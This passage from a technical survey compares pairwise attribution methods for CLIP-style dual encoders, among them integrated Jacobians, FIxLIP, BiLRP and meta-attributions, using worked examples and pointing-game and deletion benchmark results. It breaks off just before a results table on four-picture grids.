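Attributions of cosine similarity can go wrong when a baseline has a zero embedding. Möller and colleagues argue that this case is safe because the numerical integration never uses the baseline itself, but in the original additive scene, points near the baseline still cause errors. If each tower scales its embedding to length one, the correct pairs get 0.125 and the wrong pairs −0.125 with one integration step. The values are ±2.53 with 50 steps and ±5.77 with 500. The signs are right, but the sizes grow without limit, and the entries always add up to 0 although the cosine similarity is 1. Computing the table for the raw dot product and then dividing every entry by the product of the two embeddings' lengths avoids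 this. It gives 0.25 for each correct pair, 0 for the others and a total of 1. An unshifted CLIP model should have this problem only if a baseline's embedding is very short.

### Other ways to divide up the towers

Integrated Jacobians are one of several methods that combine slopes or relevance from the two towers. Janizek and colleagues' method, Integrated Hessians, works for any smooth model, including those that aren't dual encoders. It treats the image and caption as a single input x with a baseline x′. An integrated-gradients attribution is itself a function of the input, so integrated gradients can be applied to it again, which measures how much feature j affected the attribution of feature i. For two different features, the result is

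Γ_ij = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

Integrated Hessians move both inputs from baseline to full strength together, whereas integrated Jacobians also combine inputs at different strengths, such as a faint image with an almost complete caption. Besides patch-token pairs, integrated Hessians give values for pairs of patches, pairs of tokens and each feature with itself.

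For a product of one patch and one token, Integrated Hessians assigns a quarter of the credit to each of the two orderings of the pair, a quarter to the patch alone and a quarter to the token alone. Janizek and colleagues interpret the values for single features as main effects, which remain after subtracting the interactions. A product of two features has no main effects when the baseline is zero, so that interpretation doesn't suit a dual encoder. The pair values still rank the links correctly in an additive model, but they contain only half the credit.

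Integrated Hessians also work poorly on networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace the ReLU units with a smooth approximation. A dual encoder would need this replacement only for pairs of patches or pairs of tokens, because the mixed derivative for a patch-token pair is a product of first derivatives from the two towers.

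Janizek and colleagues also tested Integrated Hessians, their method, on planted interactions. They generated five independent random features and calculated labels from either products of pairs of features or their minimum and maximum. Integrated Hessians ranked the true interactions more accurately than the other methods they tried. This is encouraging, but each feature was a single number, and a patch in a vision transformer is much harder to separate from its neighbours.

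#### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from a network's output, dividing each unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to how much they contributed to its activation. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended this to pairs of inputs with BiLRP. The method runs the propagation separately for every embedding coordinate in both towers, multiplies the relevances for each pair of inputs, and sums over the coordinates. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes both BiLRP and integrated Jacobians as products of two Jacobian-like matrices. BiLRP builds these matrices from rules for each layer, while integrated Jacobians are built from averaged slopes.

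BiLRP has a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to positive connections. With γ = 0, it reduces to Hessian × Product, a simpler method that multiplies the slopes at the input by the input values. In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the slopes don't change along a line from zero. Hessian × Product therefore gives the same table as integrated Jacobians with a zero baseline. CLIP's transformers don't have this property, so the two methods can give different results.

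Eberle and colleagues' main test comes close to a planted-map test. They trained a small network to count the matching digits in two random six-digit sequences, reaching a mean squared error of about 0.001, then compared each method's 6 × 6 table with the known matches. Hessian × Product found most of the pattern but added some spurious negative values, and BiLRP with γ = 0.09 removed much of this error. Two cruder methods did poorly, including one that used the sizes of the input values and nothing from the network.

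They argue that these known matches are a fair standard because the trained network computes the same function as a hand-written matching rule, which is a stronger guarantee than high accuracy on a task with several possible shortcuts. But gradients also depend on how the network responds to inputs slightly different from any real digit, which training did not control. Some of the false negative values could therefore accurately describe the network. Unlike CLIP, the test passes both sequences through the same network, which learned from exact match counts rather than by contrastive training. A small, non-zero γ worked best when checked against the known matches, but a user explaining an ordinary model would not have these matches to help choose γ.

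#### Interaction-CAM and ITSM

*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) introduced Interaction-CAM to explain the similarity between two images. It combines the activations and gradients of both images and produces an importance map for each. Moeller and colleagues show that, written as a table of pairs, it is a special case of integrated Jacobians with a single integration step and zero baselines:

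A_ij = aᵢ (Σ_k ∂g_k/∂aᵢ · ∂h_k/∂bⱼ) bⱼ.

This is the pairwise version of gradient times input, and it has the same problem with flat slopes. Its baseline also differs from a black image, because both methods are usually applied to a hidden layer, where the zero vector may not correspond to any real picture.

The image-text similarity map (ITSM) applies CLIP's final projection to every patch vector and token vector separately and takes their dot products, without using gradients. This would be exact if the model added up those vectors, but CLIP's score depends on the final states of the extra image vector and the end-of-caption marker, so the final states of the patches have no effect on it. ITSM can therefore give a patch a high value because its vector resembles a word's, even though deleting that final vector wouldn't change the score. Moeller and colleagues also tried using vectors from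 an earlier layer, which avoids this problem but ignores what the remaining layers do with them. Both versions of ITSM did much worse than integrated Jacobians on their photograph benchmarks.

In the invented additive scene, with zero baselines and the raw dot product, all of these methods credit exactly the four correct pairs. A planted-map test can distinguish the methods only if the model has attention or some other nonlinearity.

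### Integration steps and hidden layers

Moeller and colleagues say that the number of integration steps is the method's only adjustable setting, though users also have to choose the baselines and the layer. More steps are always better in principle, but each requires a forward pass, plus a backward pass for every embedding coordinate. The number needed depends heavily on the layer. In the 2023 experiments on text, Möller and colleagues' best model needed only 50 steps at layer nine for the table's total to come within about 0.005 of the score. At layer seven it needed 1,000 steps for an error of about 0.002, and for earlier layers the error had not begun to settle after 2,500. Another model of the same depth had an error of about 0.01 at the input after 2,500 steps, so these step counts don't transfer from one model to another.

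A correct total is also a weak check, because errors in different cells can cancel out. In the cosine example above, the total stayed the same as the number of steps increased, while the individual cells kept growing.

For CLIP, Moeller and colleagues use 50 steps and the second-last hidden layer of each tower. The derivation applies to a hidden layer as it does to the input, with the hidden vectors replacing a and b and the remaining layers replacing the towers. But the credit in the resulting table goes to positions in that layer, and attention has already mixed information between them.

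Suppose an attention layer in the image tower fills the left position with 30 per cent of the left patch's vector and 70 per cent of the right patch's, and does the reverse on the right. The hidden vectors are then (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3). They still add up to (1, 1), so the score is the same, but the table for "red" and "blue" depends on where the attribution stops:

| | Input: red | Input: blue | Hidden layer: red | Hidden layer: blue |
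|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (red square) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Right (blue circle) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Each table is correct for the layer it describes. But someone who drew the hidden-layer values over the picture would wrongly conclude that the model matched "red" with the blue circle. The row and column sums are identical, so comparing totals would not reveal the mistake. Researchers can use planted data to measure how much real towers mix positions.

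Hidden layers also contain an extra vector that represents the whole image. By the second-to-last layer, this vector may already contain much of the information that determines the score. A heat map of the patches omits the credit this vector receives, because that credit doesn't belong to any patch, so researchers should report it separately. The same applies to the end-of-caption marker in the text tower.

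The choice of layer can change the sign of a word's contribution. In one of Möller and colleagues' sentence pairs, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of one sentence and received negative values at layers seven and eleven, but not at the output. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, 38 per cent of the values at layer eleven were negative, while 95 per cent of those at the output were positive. Moeller and colleagues interpret negative values in CLIP as penalties for mismatches. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders* sets them to zero as unreliable, and reports that this predicted human gaze better than keeping them. Setting them to zero is reasonable for predicting gaze, but the gaze result doesn't show that the negative values misrepresent the model.

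Looking only at the largest values is also risky, because they may show real links without explaining most of the score. In the same 1,000 sentence pairs, the largest 5 per cent of entries added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78 per cent of the entries to bring the standard deviation below 5 points.

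Mixing in the text tower also makes it harder to analyse captions word by word. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders* uses pictures with captions such as "The boy will eat the cake" and finds that credit shifts towards the cake at "eat the", before the caption mentions it. It argues that the model could not have looked ahead, since CLIP's text tokens attend only to earlier ones. This keeps "cake" out of the hidden vector for "eat". But the study encodes the complete sentence, and the end-of-caption marker attends to both words, so the slopes that determine how much credit "eat" receives can depend on "cake". Ending the caption at "eat the" and recomputing the table would rule this out.

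## How do masking methods credit pairs of words and regions?

Masking methods hide some of the patches and tokens, score what remains, and infer each pair's credit from changes in the score. They need only scores, so they work on any model that returns one, whereas integrated Jacobians need the gradients of both the image and text encoders. Their weakness is that most of the scores are for images and captions with parts missing.

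### Deleting one patch and one token

The simplest masking method calculates a pair-deletion score for each patch-token pair. Let a⁻ be the image with one patch blanked out and b⁻ the caption with one token removed. The pair-deletion score is

s(a, b) − s(a⁻, b) − s(a, b⁻) + s(a⁻, b⁻).

This is the previous section's four-score difference D, applied to one patch and one token instead of the whole image and caption. It is positive if the patch adds more to the score when the token is present.

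In a dual encoder, each of the four scores is a dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding, so the expression factorises:

[g(a) − g(a⁻)] · [h(b) − h(b⁻)].

The left bracket doesn't depend on the token and the right bracket doesn't depend on the patch, so each can be computed once and reused across the full table. For 196 patches and 30 tokens, the image tower encodes the whole picture and 196 versions with one patch missing, and the text tower encodes the whole caption and 30 versions with one token missing. These 228 encodings give all 5,880 pair-deletion scores. A model whose words and patches attend to each other would need a separate run for every pair. The factorisation also holds for cosine similarity, which scales each embedding to length one, although the scaling changes the values.

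Models A and B, the two additive models for the caption "red, blue", show what the double deletion adds. Model A matches the colours correctly and Model B swaps them. For the left patch, which is red, and the word "red", the scores are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 2 | 2 |
| Left patch deleted | 1 | 1 |
| "Red" deleted | 1 | 1 |
| Both deleted | 1 | 0 |
| Pair-deletion score | 1 | 0 |

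The models differ only when both the patch and the word are missing, and no first-order map of the full caption includes that case. Doing the same for the other three pairs recovers both models' tables exactly.

Deleting one patch at a time can be misleading because real towers aren't additive. For example, a picture might have two red patches and the caption "red", with an image tower that detects the colour if at least one patch is present. Deleting either patch leaves the score at 1 because the other still supplies the colour. Both pair-deletion scores are therefore 0, although the two patches together produce the whole score. If the tower detects the colour only when both patches are present, deleting either one lowers the score to 0. Both pairs then get 1, and the table adds up to twice the original score.

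### Averaging over many masks

FIxLIP avoids relying on a single context by hiding many patches and tokens at once, in many random combinations. Baniecki and colleagues treat the patches and tokens as players in a cooperative game. The value of any group of players is the score the model gives when only those patches and tokens are visible. FIxLIP then fits a simpler formula to these values:

score of a mask ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ.

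e₀ is a constant, the first sum runs over every visible patch and token, and the second runs over every visible pair, including pairs of patches and pairs of tokens. The fit minimises the average squared error over random masks that keep each patch or token with probability p. All masks count equally at p = 0.5, and a higher p gives more weight to masks that hide less.

The resulting pair terms are weighted Banzhaf interactions. Each is the average of the four-score difference for that pair when every other patch and token is kept at random with probability p. As p approaches 1, the others are rarely hidden and the pair term approaches the pair-deletion score.

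For a dual encoder, this average also factorises because the masks hide patches and tokens independently. Each patch-token term is the dot product of the average change in the image embedding when the patch reappears and the average change in the text embedding when the token reappears. Integrated Jacobians have the same form, u_p·v_t. The three methods therefore differ only in how they measure what a patch or token contributes to its own tower's embedding, which they do by averaging slopes, making one deletion, or making many random deletions.

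In the picture with two red patches, these choices lead to different credit for each patch paired with "red" (our own calculation):

| | Pair-deletion | FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | FIxLIP, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either patch is enough | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both patches are needed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

FIxLIP credits the redundant patches that the pair-deletion score misses, but at p = 0.5 its patch-token terms are the same for both towers. (Integrated Jacobians also give 0.5 in all four cases.) The term for the pair of patches distinguishes the towers. It is −0.5 when either patch is enough and +0.5 when both are needed.

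Baniecki and colleagues show a real case in which a same-side pair seems to matter. In a photograph of a clock, one patch contains the first letters of the word "town" on a sign. This patch has strong pair terms with another patch of the same word and with the caption token "town". Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the two patches and the token all act together. FIxLIP can represent this three-way effect only indirectly because its formula has no terms for groups larger than pairs.

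FIxLIP's constant and single terms account for the part of the score that belongs to no patch-token pair. In the previous section's example with non-zero baselines, this part was 0.64 of the 2.64 score, and integrated Jacobians left it out. FIxLIP assigns 0.04 of it to the constant and 0.1 to each of the two patches and four tokens, while the eight pair terms keep their correct values.

But a single term doesn't always measure what a patch or word does by itself. When either red patch is enough, FIxLIP with p = 0.5 gives "red" a single term of 0.25, although the word scores 0 against a blank picture. This happens because the formula has only single and pair terms to approximate a joint effect of three features. For the same reason, the terms need not add up to the score. Here they total 1.125 at p = 0.5 and 1.027 at p = 0.7, while the true score is 1. The higher p fits the full input better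 but the fully masked input worse, where the formula gives −0.343 instead of 0.

### Banzhaf or Shapley

Shapley interactions average the same four-score difference as Banzhaf interactions, but with different weights. Both treat interchangeable features equally and give nothing to a feature that never affects the score. One of several Shapley variants, the faithful Shapley interaction, which Baniecki and colleagues discuss as the main alternative, also comes from fitting terms for single features and pairs to masked scores. Its terms add up exactly to the difference between the full score and the fully masked score. For the two redundant red patches, they total 1.

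Baniecki and colleagues prefer the Banzhaf version for two reasons. It lets the user choose p, which controls how heavily the masks damage the input. It also lets the user sample image masks and text masks separately. They say it is unknown whether the Shapley weights can be split this way.

The second problem may be avoidable for pair terms. The formulas in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* imply that a faithful Shapley pair term is the average of the Banzhaf pair term over all values of p, weighted by 6p(1 − p). Researchers could therefore calculate Banzhaf terms at several values of p, with separate image and text masks each time, and combine them using these weights. A Shapley interaction thus mixes results from light and heavy masking, with most weight near p = 0.5, whereas FIxLIP uses a single masking level.

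### What the calculation costs

An input with 226 patches and tokens has 2²²⁶ possible masks, so FIxLIP has to sample them. Its cross-modal estimator draws one set of masked images and one set of masked captions, encodes each once, and scores every image against every caption. Baniecki and colleagues use a budget of 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, scores per explanation. For a picture of 49 patches and a caption of ten tokens, their rule for dividing the budget gives roughly 7,100 masked images and 300 masked captions. The encoders then process about 7,400 inputs, rather than a new image and caption for each of the 2.1 million scores.

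On one SigLIP-2 model, this made the model's part of the work more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. The remaining time is spent on steps such as sampling masks and fitting the formula. The Shapley version can't reuse encodings, so it could compute only 2¹⁷ scores, about 131,000, in a similar running time. First-order methods take about a second. Integrated Jacobians are limited by memory instead, and the official code failed on captions of more than 24 tokens when the image had 196 patches.

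The 2.1 million scores carry less information than 2.1 million independent ones, because each masked image appears in hundreds of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the fitting error is unbiased and put bounds on its variance. In the example above, their upper bound is the variance that about 284 independent masks would give. The true variance may be far lower than this bound guarantees. The bound applies to the fitting error, not the individual pair terms. Repeating the calculation with new masks would show how much those terms vary.

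A user who wants only the patch-token terms could skip the fit. For each patch, they could average the embeddings of the masked images that show it and subtract the average of those that hide it, then do the same for each token using the masked texts. The dot product of a patch's difference and a token's difference estimates the same pair term, using the same 7,400 encodings. This method follows from the factorisation, but Baniecki and colleagues don't appear to use it.

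For larger inputs, FIxLIP also limits the number of terms. An input with 196 patches and 30 tokens has 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues either keep only the 5,880 patch-token pairs or select a total of 72 patches and tokens with the largest first-order values, which leaves 2,556 pairs. By their rule, the 72 would consist of 62 patches and ten tokens, so only 620 of the 5,880 patch-token pairs would get a value.

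Selecting by first-order value can miss strong links that cancel out, which is the problem pairwise methods were meant to solve. For example, a patch that contributes +1 with "red" and −1 with "blue" has a row sum of 0, so the filter would discard it. Keeping all patch-token pairs avoids this. Leaving out patch-patch and token-token pairs shouldn't bias the patch-token terms if the formula keeps its constant, single-patch and single-token terms, because the masks hide each patch and token independently.

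### InteractionLIME's bilinear fit

An earlier method, InteractionLIME, fits an even simpler formula. It comes from Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, and Moeller and colleagues credit it with pioneering the attribution of caption-image interactions in CLIP. It approximates the model near the given input with a bilinear function, which is linear in the image features when the caption is fixed and linear in the caption features when the image is fixed. In its plainest form, such a function of two masks is

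c + Σ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ,

where xᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if not, yⱼ does the same for token j, and the weight Wᵢⱼ is the pair's attribution.

This form is exact for additive towers with zero baselines, but its lack of single terms can create false links. Suppose a patch adds 0.3 to the score whether or not the caption contains a certain word. Over the four combinations of patch and word, the scores are 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.3. The best bilinear fit has a constant of 0.1 and a pair weight of 0.2, which links the patch to an unrelated word. A formula with single terms, like FIxLIP's, assigns the 0.3 to the patch alone.

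Moeller and colleagues object that InteractionLIME explains the approximation instead of the original model, and that it requires extra optimisation and tuning. Both objections also apply to FIxLIP to some degree, but the one about approximation is weaker because, with enough masks, each FIxLIP pair term equals a well-defined average of the model's own scores, even if the fitted formula predicts other scores poorly. Baniecki and colleagues found no public code for InteractionLIME, which makes it harder to compare the methods directly.

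### Masking the input of another attribution method

Meta-attributions combine masking with methods that look inside the model. They measure how masking one feature changes the first-order attribution of another. *Metagame* defines the influence of feature j on feature i in three steps:

1. Keep feature i visible and choose any first-order method, such as integrated gradients.
2. Calculate the attribution of i with different subsets of the other features masked.
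3. Give j its Shapley value in this new game, which is the average change in i's attribution when j reappears.

The individual effect of feature i is its attribution when all other features are masked. Its original attribution is the sum of this individual effect and the other features' influences.

The earlier example f = x₁ + x₁x₂² illustrates the calculation. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, integrated gradients gave x₁ an attribution of 4/3. If x₂ is masked, the function reduces to x₁ and the attribution falls to 1. The individual effect of x₁ is therefore 1 and the influence of x₂ on it is 1/3. For x₂, the attribution is 2/3 with x₁ present and 0 without it, so all of it comes from x₁. *Metagame* derives general formulas, which give these values:

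| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Influence of x₂ on x₁ | Influence of x₁ on x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-attribution of gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta-attribution of integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Meta-attribution of Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Integrated Hessians | 10/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2 |

The joint term x₁x₂² and the pair-deletion score both equal 1. When meta-attributions start from integrated gradients or Shapley values, the two influences also add up to 1. Integrated Hessians assign only 4/9 to the pair and, as in the previous section, spread the rest over the individual effects. *Metagame* attributes this to varying both features together, which its own method avoids by keeping one fixed. However, meta-attributions don't correct an overcount in the method they start from, so the two influences add up to 4 for gradient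 times input.

The table also shows that the influences can differ in the two directions. This asymmetry comes from the first-order method, although *Metagame* presents it as information about which feature affects which. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x₂ because x₂ is squared in the product, while Shapley values split the same term equally. Neither result means that one feature acts on the other inside the model.

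For dual encoders, *Metagame* masks only the caption, which is how the credit was split in the "hot dog" example. One could also mask patches and see how the text map changes, but *Metagame* leaves this to future work. If the image map is linear in the text embedding, as Grad-ECLIP's is before it removes negative values, the result is again the product of an image share, which comes from the chosen map, and the token's Shapley share of the text embedding.

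The product form also explains why a poor image map leads to poor meta-attributions. MaskCLIP scores each patch by comparing a vector from the last layer with the caption's embedding. On MetaCLIP-2, which has 32 layers and about two billion parameters, MaskCLIP produced uninterpretable maps, and *Metagame* dropped the combination from its results. *Metagame* hypothesizes that by the last layer each patch's vector contains information from the whole image. If so, masking caption words would not restore the lost information about position.

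### Grouping tokens by grammar

Hiding tokens one at a time can break up words. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) applies FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a dual encoder trained on scientific images and their captions. The model's tokenizer splits "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". A mask that hides "dle" but keeps "sad" leaves an unrelated word in the caption.

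ParseFIxLIP, a variant of FIxLIP by Rymarski and colleagues, hides related tokens together. A dependency parser works out which words modify which, and the method merges each head word with its modifiers. For example, "saddle embolus" becomes a single player. FIxLIP then runs as usual on the smaller set of players. Rymarski and colleagues also tried merging tokens only into whole words and merging them into noun phrases.

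On 128 short radiology captions, grouping by noun phrase or by modifier gave a median rank correlation close to 0.9 between the fitted formula and the model's masked scores, higher than with single tokens. For captions of more than 30 words, grouping improved adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalises extra terms, but single tokens did slightly better at finding the patches and tokens whose removal changes the score most. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the single-token version picked up the model's scattered attention to background noise and adverbs, which grouping is designed to ignore. But if the model does respond to adverbs, a faithful explanation should include them.

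The better fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the two versions predict different scores. Grouping removes every mask that would split a phrase, and the scores for those masks may be the hardest to predict. Rymarski and colleagues attribute the poor adjusted R² of single tokens partly to the penalty for having more than 70 variables. But 70 variables make only about 2,500 singles and pairs, and with 50,000 masks the penalty for that many terms would lower an R² of 0.70 to about 0.68. Unless they calculated adjusted R² on far fewer masks, the penalty can't explain the negative values they found in two cases.

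Their heat maps look cleaner after grouping, which they count as an advantage for clinicians. Grouping guarantees some of this, because four fragments that share one value can't receive conflicting ones. Grouping "hot dog" would correctly link the whole phrase to the sausage and avoid dividing a joint effect that has no natural division. But the map would no longer show whether the model used both words. A model that ignored "right" in "the right kidney" could get the same map as one that used it. The result also depends on the parser, which in one caption separated "breast" from "nodule".

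### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods assume that the model's response to a masked input is evidence of how it handles the intact one. CLIP learned from ordinary pictures and captions, so its training did not directly constrain how it embeds a picture full of blank squares. If masking moves the embedding in an arbitrary direction, the pair values will partly reflect the effect of the blank squares themselves.

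FIxLIP sets hidden patches to zero after the model's standard colour adjustment, which makes them an average colour rather than black. A shape of exactly that colour would get no credit, just as a black shape gets none from integrated Jacobians with a black baseline. For text, FIxLIP excludes the hidden tokens from attention and leaves the others in their original positions. Baniecki and colleagues checked that the score of a fully masked input stays about the same for captions of different lengths, but this doesn't show that partly masked inputs behave normally.

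One of their examples is hard to interpret for this reason. They hid the faces of a man and a child in a restaurant photograph and reduced the caption to something like "a man a child smiling at a in a". The score fell below that of the fully masked pair. They take this to mean that the model detects a mismatch between the words and the masked photograph, which is plausible, but the broken sentence could also have lowered the score.

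Their main remedy is to choose p above 0.5. They report that formulas fitted at p = 0.7 predicted scores for heavily masked inputs (p = 0.3) much better than the reverse. This supports using the higher setting to predict masked scores, but it doesn't make the inputs realistic, because p = 0.7 still hides about 15 of 49 patches on average, or 59 of 196. With 49 patches, only about one mask in a thousand hides five or fewer. The pair-deletion score stays much closer to the training data by hiding one patch and one token, but it can't detect redundant patches, because that requires hiding several patches at once.

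The product form somewhat reduces the error that blanking a patch introduces. Any distortion enters the patch's whole row, but each cell multiplies it by the change that one token makes to the text embedding. A distortion therefore cancels out if it shifts the score equally with and without the token, but one that happens to resemble "red" would produce a false link between the blanked patch and that word.

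Gradient methods partly share this problem, because integrated Jacobians average slopes over faded images, which are also unlike photographs. Meta-attributions on CLIP keep the picture whole and alter only the caption. *Metagame* compared removing words, hiding them from the attention layers, and replacing them with a filler. The choice changed the average result on its grid test by at most 0.05. The captions were lists of one to four object names, which are still normal captions after a word is removed, so this result may not hold for full sentences.

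## How have the methods scored on photographs and composite images?

Most published tests of pairwise attribution on CLIP models compare the credit with the known positions of objects. Some use photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the objects, and others use grids of several photographs pasted together. In both, the correct answer is where a person would look for the object, so the score depends on the model as well as on the attribution method.

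### Pointing at boxed objects

Moeller and colleagues took about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 8,000 from Flickr30k, a similar collection. They tested only objects that were named in the caption, were the only one of their class in the photograph, and had a box larger than one patch. For a caption containing "dog", they compared the "dog" column of the patch-token table with the dog's box.

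This comparison is known as the pointing game, and it has two scores. Accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the patch with the highest value lies inside the box. Energy is the percentage of the positive credit that falls inside the box. These are the results for OpenAI's CLIP with 16-pixel patches:

| Method | COCO accuracy | COCO median energy | Flickr30k accuracy | Flickr30k median energy |
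|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 64.4 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 38.6 | 51.4 | 33.5 |
| ITSM, hidden layer | 38.1 | 29.8 | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 25.8 |
| ITSM, output layer | 21.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 | 19.5 |

Integrated Jacobians score highest by a wide margin, and their lead is similar on a second model, trained on the public LAION collection and fine-tuned on COCO (83.2 per cent accuracy against 58.4 for Interaction-CAM). Moeller and colleagues had to write their own version of InteractionLIME because they had no public code, so its low score may partly reflect their implementation. Their table also gives Interaction-CAM exactly the same Flickr30k scores for both models, which looks like a copying error, so the COCO results are safer to rely on.

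The percentages have no fixed chance level, which complicates comparisons between classes. A map spread evenly over the photograph would have an energy equal to the box's share of the picture, which is high for a close-up of an elephant and low for a cell phone. In the LAION model before fine-tuning, average energy ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. Moeller and colleagues interpret such differences as gaps in what the model has learned, but box size probably accounts for some of them.

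The comparison also has no row for a map of the whole caption. Many captions describe one large object, so such a map would often point to that object's box without linking it to any particular word. The table does not include a first-order method either, although one could be tested in the same game with "dog" as the entire caption.

### What changes when only the model changes

Moeller and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for five epochs on training pairs from the same collections. They kept the usual contrastive objective, so the models still received no boxes or other information about positions. The attribution method stayed the same too, but the scores rose:

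| Model and test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Median energy before | Median energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, COCO | 79.0 | 82.9 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| OpenAI, Flickr30k | 72.1 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 73.4 |
| LAION, COCO | 63.3 | 83.2 | 49.4 | 71.1 |
| LAION, Flickr30k | 52.0 | 61.8 | 38.2 | 54.6 |

On COCO, fine-tuning raised the LAION model's pointing-game accuracy by about 20 points, nearly as much as the 24-point gap between integrated Jacobians and Interaction-CAM on OpenAI's model. The pointing game therefore measures the model and the method together. Before fine-tuning, integrated Jacobians missed the box in 37 per cent of cases for the LAION model, and we can't determine from the score how many of those misses were due to the method.

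The improvement from fine-tuning counts in the method's favour, because a method that highlighted conspicuous objects regardless of the model's weights would not have improved. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the models had become better at matching words to regions, which is the natural reading if one already trusts the attributions. But fine-tuning could also have made the models easier to attribute, for example by making their embeddings change more smoothly along the path from the black image. Comparing the attributions with the boxes can't show which explanation is right.

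Comparing methods on one fixed model avoids this problem because every method then explains the same weights. But methods still score higher when their attributions match the boxes, even where the model relies on the background.

### Deleting patches while the caption stays whole

Deletion tests evaluate attributions using the model's own score instead of human annotations. Moeller and colleagues removed image patches in order of attribution, highest first, and recorded the similarity score after each removal. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, which gives a small area under the score curve. The insertion test adds patches in the same order, so a larger area is better. They also ran both tests on the caption's tokens, leaving the image unchanged.

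For OpenAI's model, the area under the patch-deletion curve, where lower is better, was 16.33 with integrated Jacobians and 20.47 with a random order. No other method clearly beat random. InteractionLIME scored 20.25, the hidden-layer version of ITSM 20.91, Interaction-CAM 21.04, and the output version of ITSM 23.97. Integrated Jacobians also beat random on patch insertion, where higher is better, with 24.43 against 20.47.

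InteractionLIME and integrated Jacobians scored closer together on text than on images. On OpenAI's model, InteractionLIME almost matched integrated Jacobians, with a token-deletion area of 1.07 against 1.06 (lower is better), and it beat them on the fine-tuned LAION model, with 4.05 against 4.32. InteractionLIME seems to capture which words matter but not which image patches matter.

However, these tests barely measure whether a method pairs words with the right patches. To rank patches for a whole caption, a pairwise method has to reduce each row of its table to one number. A table that confused Model A with Model B, which swaps "red" and "blue", would therefore produce the same deletion curve as the correct table. This may also be why Interaction-CAM came second in the pointing game, which uses single columns, but did no better than random here.

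Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that deletion also produces images unlike those in the training data, so they added a test that changes the caption but keeps it a normal sentence.

### Swapped words and negative credit

A hard negative caption replaces one object in a correct caption with another plausible object that isn't in the picture, so "a dog on a sofa" might become "a cat on a sofa". Moeller and colleagues wrote such captions by hand for a sample of 100 COCO pairs and generated more from templates for a dataset called HNC. For each pair, they checked whether the swap lowered the model's score and whether it also lowered the credit between the swapped word and the object's box.

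| | COCO | HNC |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score fell | 95.2% | 89.1% |
| Credit for the word and the box fell | 95.2% | 74.1% |

The entries in the table of integrated Jacobians add up to the model's score, apart from the baseline terms, so a fall in the score nearly always appears somewhere in the table. The test shows whether the fall appears in the expected cells. On HNC, the score must have fallen without a matching fall in those cells for at least 15 per cent of the pairs (89.1 − 74.1 = 15). These cases aren't necessarily errors, because changing "dog" to "cat" can alter how the text tower represents later words, and the loss may appear in those words' columns instead.

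This is a better test than a box alone because the model's score shows that the swap mattered. However, Moeller and colleagues used it to study the models, not to compare attribution methods, so their results don't show whether integrated Jacobians do better here than other methods.

They also tested photographs with at least two different objects, each mentioned in the caption. The credit between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1 per cent of cases. The credit between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6 per cent of cases, rising to 70.1 per cent after fine-tuning on COCO. Unlike the deletion tests, this test would distinguish Model A from Model B, so it is the most direct evidence from photographs that integrated Jacobians recover pairings.

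Moeller and colleagues suggest that CLIP actively penalises mismatches. Negative attributions alone don't establish this, because their sign depends on the baseline. Suppose the image tower simply adds up its patches, and the word "dog" scores 1 against the dog patch, 0.1 against a frisbee patch and 0.3 against a black patch (illustrative numbers). Integrated Jacobians measure attributions relative to a black image, so they give the dog patch 0.7 and the frisbee patch −0.2, even though the frisbee patch raises the score, by less than a black patch would. Repeating the analysis with a blurred or average-coloured baseline would show how many of the negative values stay negative.

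### Grids of four pictures

Baniecki and colleagues avoid hand-drawn boxes by pasting four photographs of different objects into a grid. A caption then names one, two, three or all four of the objects. If the grid shows a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, positive credit between "banana" and the banana picture counts as correct. So does negative credit between "banana" and any of the other three pictures. Interaction recognition is the share of credit that is correct in this sense:

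(positive credit on right pairs + size of negative credit on wrong pairs) / (total size of all credit).

They used ten classes from ImageNet, with 50 photographs of each, and arranged them into ten combinations. This gives 500 grids for each caption length. The results for CLIP with 32-pixel patches were:

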